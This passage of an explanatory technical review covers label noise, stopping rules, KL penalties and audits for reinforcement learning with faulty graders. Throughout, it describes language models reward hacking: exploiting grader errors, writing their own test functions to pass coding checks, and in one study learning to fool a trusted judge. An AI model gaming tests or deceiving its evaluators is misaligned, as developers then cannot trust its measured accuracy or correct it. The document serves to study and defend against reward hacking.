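If B is 30 and C is 10, the difference is again two points, but the standard error is only 0.63. Neighboring checkpoints tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the reduction in standard error should be largest for the close comparisons that matter most when choosing a stopping point.

Since clean labels help only where the checkpoints disagree, the developer can reduce labeling further by running both on unlabeled inputs first and labeling only the disagreements. Suppose the two checkpoints disagree on 5% of inputs: only the first is right on 3%, only the second is right on 1%, and both are wrong on 1%. Among 20,000 unlabeled inputs, they would disagree on about 1,000. Labeling those 1,000 gives the same comparison as labeling all 20,000, and the standard error falls to 0.14 points. These labels don't measure either checkpoint's overall accuracy, and comparing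 many checkpoints would increase the number of disagreements to label.

In the same ten-class example, one clean label gives as much information about the difference between the two checkpoints as about 2.2 noisy labels when 40% of the noisy labels are wrong at random, and about 27 when 80% are wrong. If noisy labels are cheap, buying more of them may be the better choice. But when the labelers share a systematic error, no number of their labels can replace clean ones, just as finding the best stopping points for Burns and colleagues' student models required true labels.

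Reported results can hide a dependence on clean labels. Liu and colleagues point out that the reported results for several methods they compare with theirs are the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training, which is the accuracy a developer would get by knowing exactly when to stop. Scoring an extended version of their own method this way raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 to 3.5 points, with the largest increase when 90% of the labels were random. Some methods use clean labels openly. Toner and Storkey describe one that uses a small clean set to decide when to stop. They also find that most studies of loss functions designed to resist label errors train for a fixed number of epochs instead of stopping early. Such results make it hard to tell how well a method would work for a developer who had no clean labels for choosing its settings.

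Clean labels are most useful for choosing between two checkpoints on inputs where the checkpoints disagree. These inputs are likely to be difficult to judge, so clean labels for them may be the hardest to get. If the experts repeat the original annotators' mistake on most of these inputs, the checkpoint that has learned the mistake will score better on the experts' labels.

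## Choosing when to stop reinforcement learning

When label errors are random, a developer can usually find a good stopping point by scoring checkpoints on held-out labels with the same kind of errors. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is the grader's reward, but it can mislead just as held-out labels do when they share the annotators' mistakes. If the grader accepts every correct answer, the average reward is the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are wrong but accepted. Growth in either share can raise the reward, so the increase doesn't show whether the model is improving or exploiting the grader.

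*Critical-State RL* (2026) gives a simple example. A single number θ grows during training, the proxy reward is 1 − e^(−θ), and the true reward is lower by cθ. With c = 0.15, the true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the proxy keeps rising. If training ends when slightly noisy scores stop improving, it ends on average at step 9.2 when the scores measure the true reward and at step 19.0 when they measure the proxy.

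Stopping late does little harm in this case, because the true reward is still 0.547. But the proxy doesn't depend on c, so the rule would also stop around step 19 if c were 0.45. By then the true reward would have peaked at 0.19 at step 2 and fallen to about −0.17, below its starting value of zero.

### What the training record can't show

Moya and colleagues prove that this problem remains even with thorough records. Their record includes every question, answer and verdict, along with the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients, but its only information about correctness comes from the grader's verdicts. They also assume that the grader accepts every correct answer, and that the grader, the mix of questions and the correctness of each answer stay fixed.

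Suppose the grader runs three tests on each program, and two different programs pass. Either both are correct, or one of them fails on an input the tests leave out. Imagine a training run in each case, with the same starting model and random choices. The model writes the same first program in both runs. The grader only runs its tests, so it returns the same verdict, and training makes the same update. The second step therefore starts from identical models, and by the same argument the two runs stay identical at every later step.

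The two records are identical, so a monitor that uses only the record raises an alarm in both cases or in neither, and is wrong in one of them. If the monitor is randomized, its chance of detecting real errors equals its chance of a false alarm. Collecting more verdicts from the same grader doesn't help.

Even if we know that exactly one of the two programs is wrong, we can't tell which, because the record is the same either way. The monitor's chances of mislabeling a given program in the two cases therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For the same reason, no method that adjusts training from the record alone can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. If the correct and incorrect programs were swapped, an update that did this would instead make correct answers rarer without making accepted errors rarer.

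A stopping rule that uses only the record has the same limitation. It would stop at the same step whether accuracy was still rising or had been falling for some time.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible truth, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. Someone who knows what the program should do may find the fault by reading the code. Gupta and Joshi describe an auditing agent that flagged all six exploited runs in one study. In another study, a language model that compared ten attempts at a time scored only 0.63 out of 1 at detecting artificial coding exploits.

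Data from earlier runs can also help in choosing when to stop. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model, using answers already labeled as correct, exploiting or neither. They then used it to forecast when exploits would make up half of a larger model's answers under eight training setups the simulator had not seen. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for a forecast based on five actual runs of each setup. A developer could use such a forecast to choose a stopping step in advance, but true reward may peak well before exploits reach half.

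### Stopping with a bound on the proxy's error

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the developer knows roughly how far the proxy reward is from the true one. They study environments with a finite number of states and actions. They describe each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by a list η of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The policy's expected reward is η · R, where R lists the reward for every action in every state. Each reward function defines a direction in which η can move, and the angle between two of these directions measures how much the reward functions disagree.

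Let R_1 be the proxy reward, ‖R_1‖ its length after removing any part that can't affect the ranking of policies, and θ the largest angle the true reward could make with it. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

(proxy reward gained) / (distance η moves) < sin θ · ‖R_1‖.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when the step would lower the reward under at least one reward function within the angle θ. If the gain per unit of distance shrinks during training, the rule's stopping point also has the best worst-case true reward.

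A walk across a map illustrates the rule in two dimensions. The proxy reward rises toward the north, and training always moves in the direction that raises it fastest. The path first runs due north, gaining one unit of proxy reward per unit of distance. It then reaches a fence, which represents the limits on what any policy can do, and has to follow the fence at 60° east of north, where the gain drops to cos 60°, or 0.5, per unit of distance.

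If the true reward could be up to 40° away from the proxy, the threshold is sin 40°, or 0.64, so training stops at the fence. If training continued, a true reward pointing 40° west of north would fall by 0.17 per unit of distance. One pointing 40° east would rise by 0.94, and stopping gives up that gain. If the bound were 20° instead, the threshold would be 0.34 and training would continue, because even the least favorable true reward would still rise.

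In 19.3% of 30,400 simulated cases, which included grids, trees and random environments, training on the proxy made the true reward rise and then fall. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of true reward from stopping early was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type of environment. The median loss was about 0.1% in random environments but more than 40% in grids with a cliff to avoid.

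If the true reward lies outside the assumed angle, the rule may protect no better than training to the end. If the assumed angle is too large, the rule stops training sooner than necessary. A developer can estimate the angle from expert judgments of the true reward, so the method may still need clean labels. For large systems, they would also have to estimate η from samples, which Karwowski and colleagues warn can be resource-intensive and noisy.

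They suggest collecting more judgments at the stopping point, using them to improve the proxy, and then continuing training. They prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward if each round supplies a more accurate proxy and the possible error shrinks to zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies a related idea throughout training, optimizing against a set of rewards sufficiently correlated with the true one.

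### Limits on distance from the starting model

Instead of setting a stopping time based on true reward, many developers rely on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual objective is

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the current model, π_ref is a reference model, usually the starting one, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the current model's answers, and it is zero when the two models are the same. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty, which is that a model maximizing a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors.

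The penalty doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives a formula for the best possible model under this objective. For any two answers y_1 and y_2 to the same question, the ratio of their probabilities is

π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2) · exp((R(y_1) − R(y_2))/β).

If the grader gives correct answers and accepted errors the same reward, training doesn't change the ratio between them. Suppose a model starts with 20% correct answers, 5% accepted errors and 75% rejected answers, and β is 0.1. Each accepted answer becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to the rejected ones. The model ends with about 80% correct answers and 20% accepted errors. If a learned reward model instead scores the errors 0.2 higher than the correct answers, only about 35% of the final answers are correct.

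Moya and colleagues calculate that if training starts at the reference model with acceptance rate p_0 and follows the exact gradient, the penalty keeps the divergence from exceeding (1 − p_0)/β. The probability of accepted errors can then change by at most the square root of half that amount. In the example, p_0 is 0.25, so at β = 0.1 the bound is 1.94, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most 10 percentage points this way would take a β of 37.5. Even the best model under that penalty would learn almost nothing, raising the acceptance rate only from 25% to about 25.5%.

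The bound also limits only how much the errors can change, so it doesn't make the model more accurate than its starting point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty also fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare answers can have hugely inflated scores. Moving a tiny share of probability to such answers can raise the average reward a great deal while adding little divergence. A grader that gives only 0 or 1 can't make errors this large.

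Choosing the penalty strength β is hard for much the same reason as choosing a stopping time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty holds back a model with a poor starting point, while a weak penalty lets the model exploit the reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that, across five environments, limiting changes in both the situations a model reaches and its actions there consistently worked better than limiting changes in its actions alone. But the comparison uses the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could identify only by measuring true reward.

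The path training takes also affects the result. In theory, periodically resetting the reference model to the current model should lead to the same end point as using a weaker penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports similar proxy rewards for the two methods but a significantly higher true reward with resets.

Restricting the direction of updates can delay exploitation longer. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary training reached a proxy reward near 0.9, which indicated exploitation, within about 50 steps. Keeping updates close to a single direction from a clean training run prevented this for all 400 steps, but also limited what the model could learn. Developers need trustworthy training data to find that direction.

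### Using audits to correct training

An audit checks whether particular answers are correct, which the record does not show. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty graders and one that was always right. With the grader that accepted near misses, using the correct grader every 10 steps was enough to turn most of the plateau into a delay. With the word that caused collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse slightly, but using the correct grader every second step prevented it.

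In most cases, the models kept the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty grader then accepted everything and provided no learning signal, so the models learned almost entirely from the correct grader's steps.

Moya and colleagues correct the update itself. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of the errors found by audits. Training follows

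g − λPh,

where λ sets the strength of the correction and P removes any part of h that points along g. The correction therefore doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate is rising at that moment, and any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. The number of errors falls if the correction is stronger than the reward's push toward them.

In their digit-replacement task, ordinary training left the model with 2.2% correct answers. With the correction, it reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The theorem assumes that the audits cover all the accepted errors. Partial audits can work if the errors they find point in a similar direction to the rest and continue to do so as the model changes.

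Random audits are much less effective when they only change the rewards for the errors they catch. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it could pass by writing its own test function. They started when 24% of its answers were exploits and trained for 40 more steps. The table gives the share of exploits in the last ten steps when each caught exploit received a penalty.

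| Accepted answers audited | How they chose them | Exploits in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 53% |
| One third | Individual answers at random | 46–56% |
| One third | Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| One third | Groups with the fewest accepted answers first | Near zero |
| One fifth | Groups with the fewest accepted answers first | 0.1–0.3% |
| One tenth | Groups with the fewest accepted answers first | 40–45% |

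The order matters because training reinforces an exploit most strongly when few other answers in its group are accepted. In a group of 16, a single accepted answer has an advantage of 3.75, while each of 12 accepted answers has an advantage of 0.56.

The size of the penalty matters too. In this task, an ordinary failure received a reward of 0.5 and a pass received 3.5. If a caught exploit also receives 0.5 and every other answer in its group has failed, the group provides no learning signal. Li and colleagues gave caught exploits −2.5, so that training would discourage them even in such a group. When they audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted answers at each step, exploits ended at 0.04% with this penalty and 46% with the reward for an ordinary failure.

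Random audits can work if each correction is scaled up to account for the unchecked answers. In a second task, two methods that did this also reduced exploits, but the resulting models' solve rate on new problems was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than that of models trained with targeted audits.

### Halting or correcting

Stopping can only return a model the run has already produced. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, accuracy fell during training, so without a correction the starting model was probably the best choice. That model had learned from examples of which 30% were correct, far below the accuracy that audits later made possible. With the near-miss grader, too, occasionally using a correct grader recovered most of the accuracy that stopping early could not.

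Halting has the advantage that the model doesn't train on the trusted verdicts. Once those verdicts affect the reward, the model can learn to exploit the kinds of mistakes the trusted grader misses, and a high score from that grader is no longer independent evidence. Li and colleagues assume a reliable trusted grader and warn about this risk. Keeping the trusted grader out of training doesn't remove the risk entirely. In one study Gupta and Joshi describe, a model trained against one set of language-model judges also learned to fool the more trusted judge that the researchers used to check it.

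A developer who corrects the reward therefore still needs separate checks to decide when to stop training. The developer can estimate the share of accepted answers that are correct by checking a random sample of them. If the grader accepts every correct answer, multiplying that share by the acceptance rate gives the true accuracy. A targeted sample would overstate the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the first five steps of Li and colleagues' programming runs, 55% to 63% of targeted audits found an exploit, compared with 44% to 46% of audits of random groups.

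The checks also have to be frequent enough to catch an exploit before it spreads to most answers. Suppose an exploit grows from 2% of answers to half of them in 50 steps. According to the growth equation for GRPO, with D/σ constant, it would make up about 5.5% of answers at step 30 and 12% at step 40. Audits every 10 steps would give useful warnings at both points, but audits every 50 steps could miss the whole rise.

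To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, an auditor would need to check 53 random answers at step 30 or 24 at step 40. Finding one exploit doesn't show that accuracy has started to fall, so deciding whether to stop training requires a larger sample. If experts take longer to check the answers than ten training steps take, the developer has to pause the run or be ready to go back to the last checkpoint that passed an audit.
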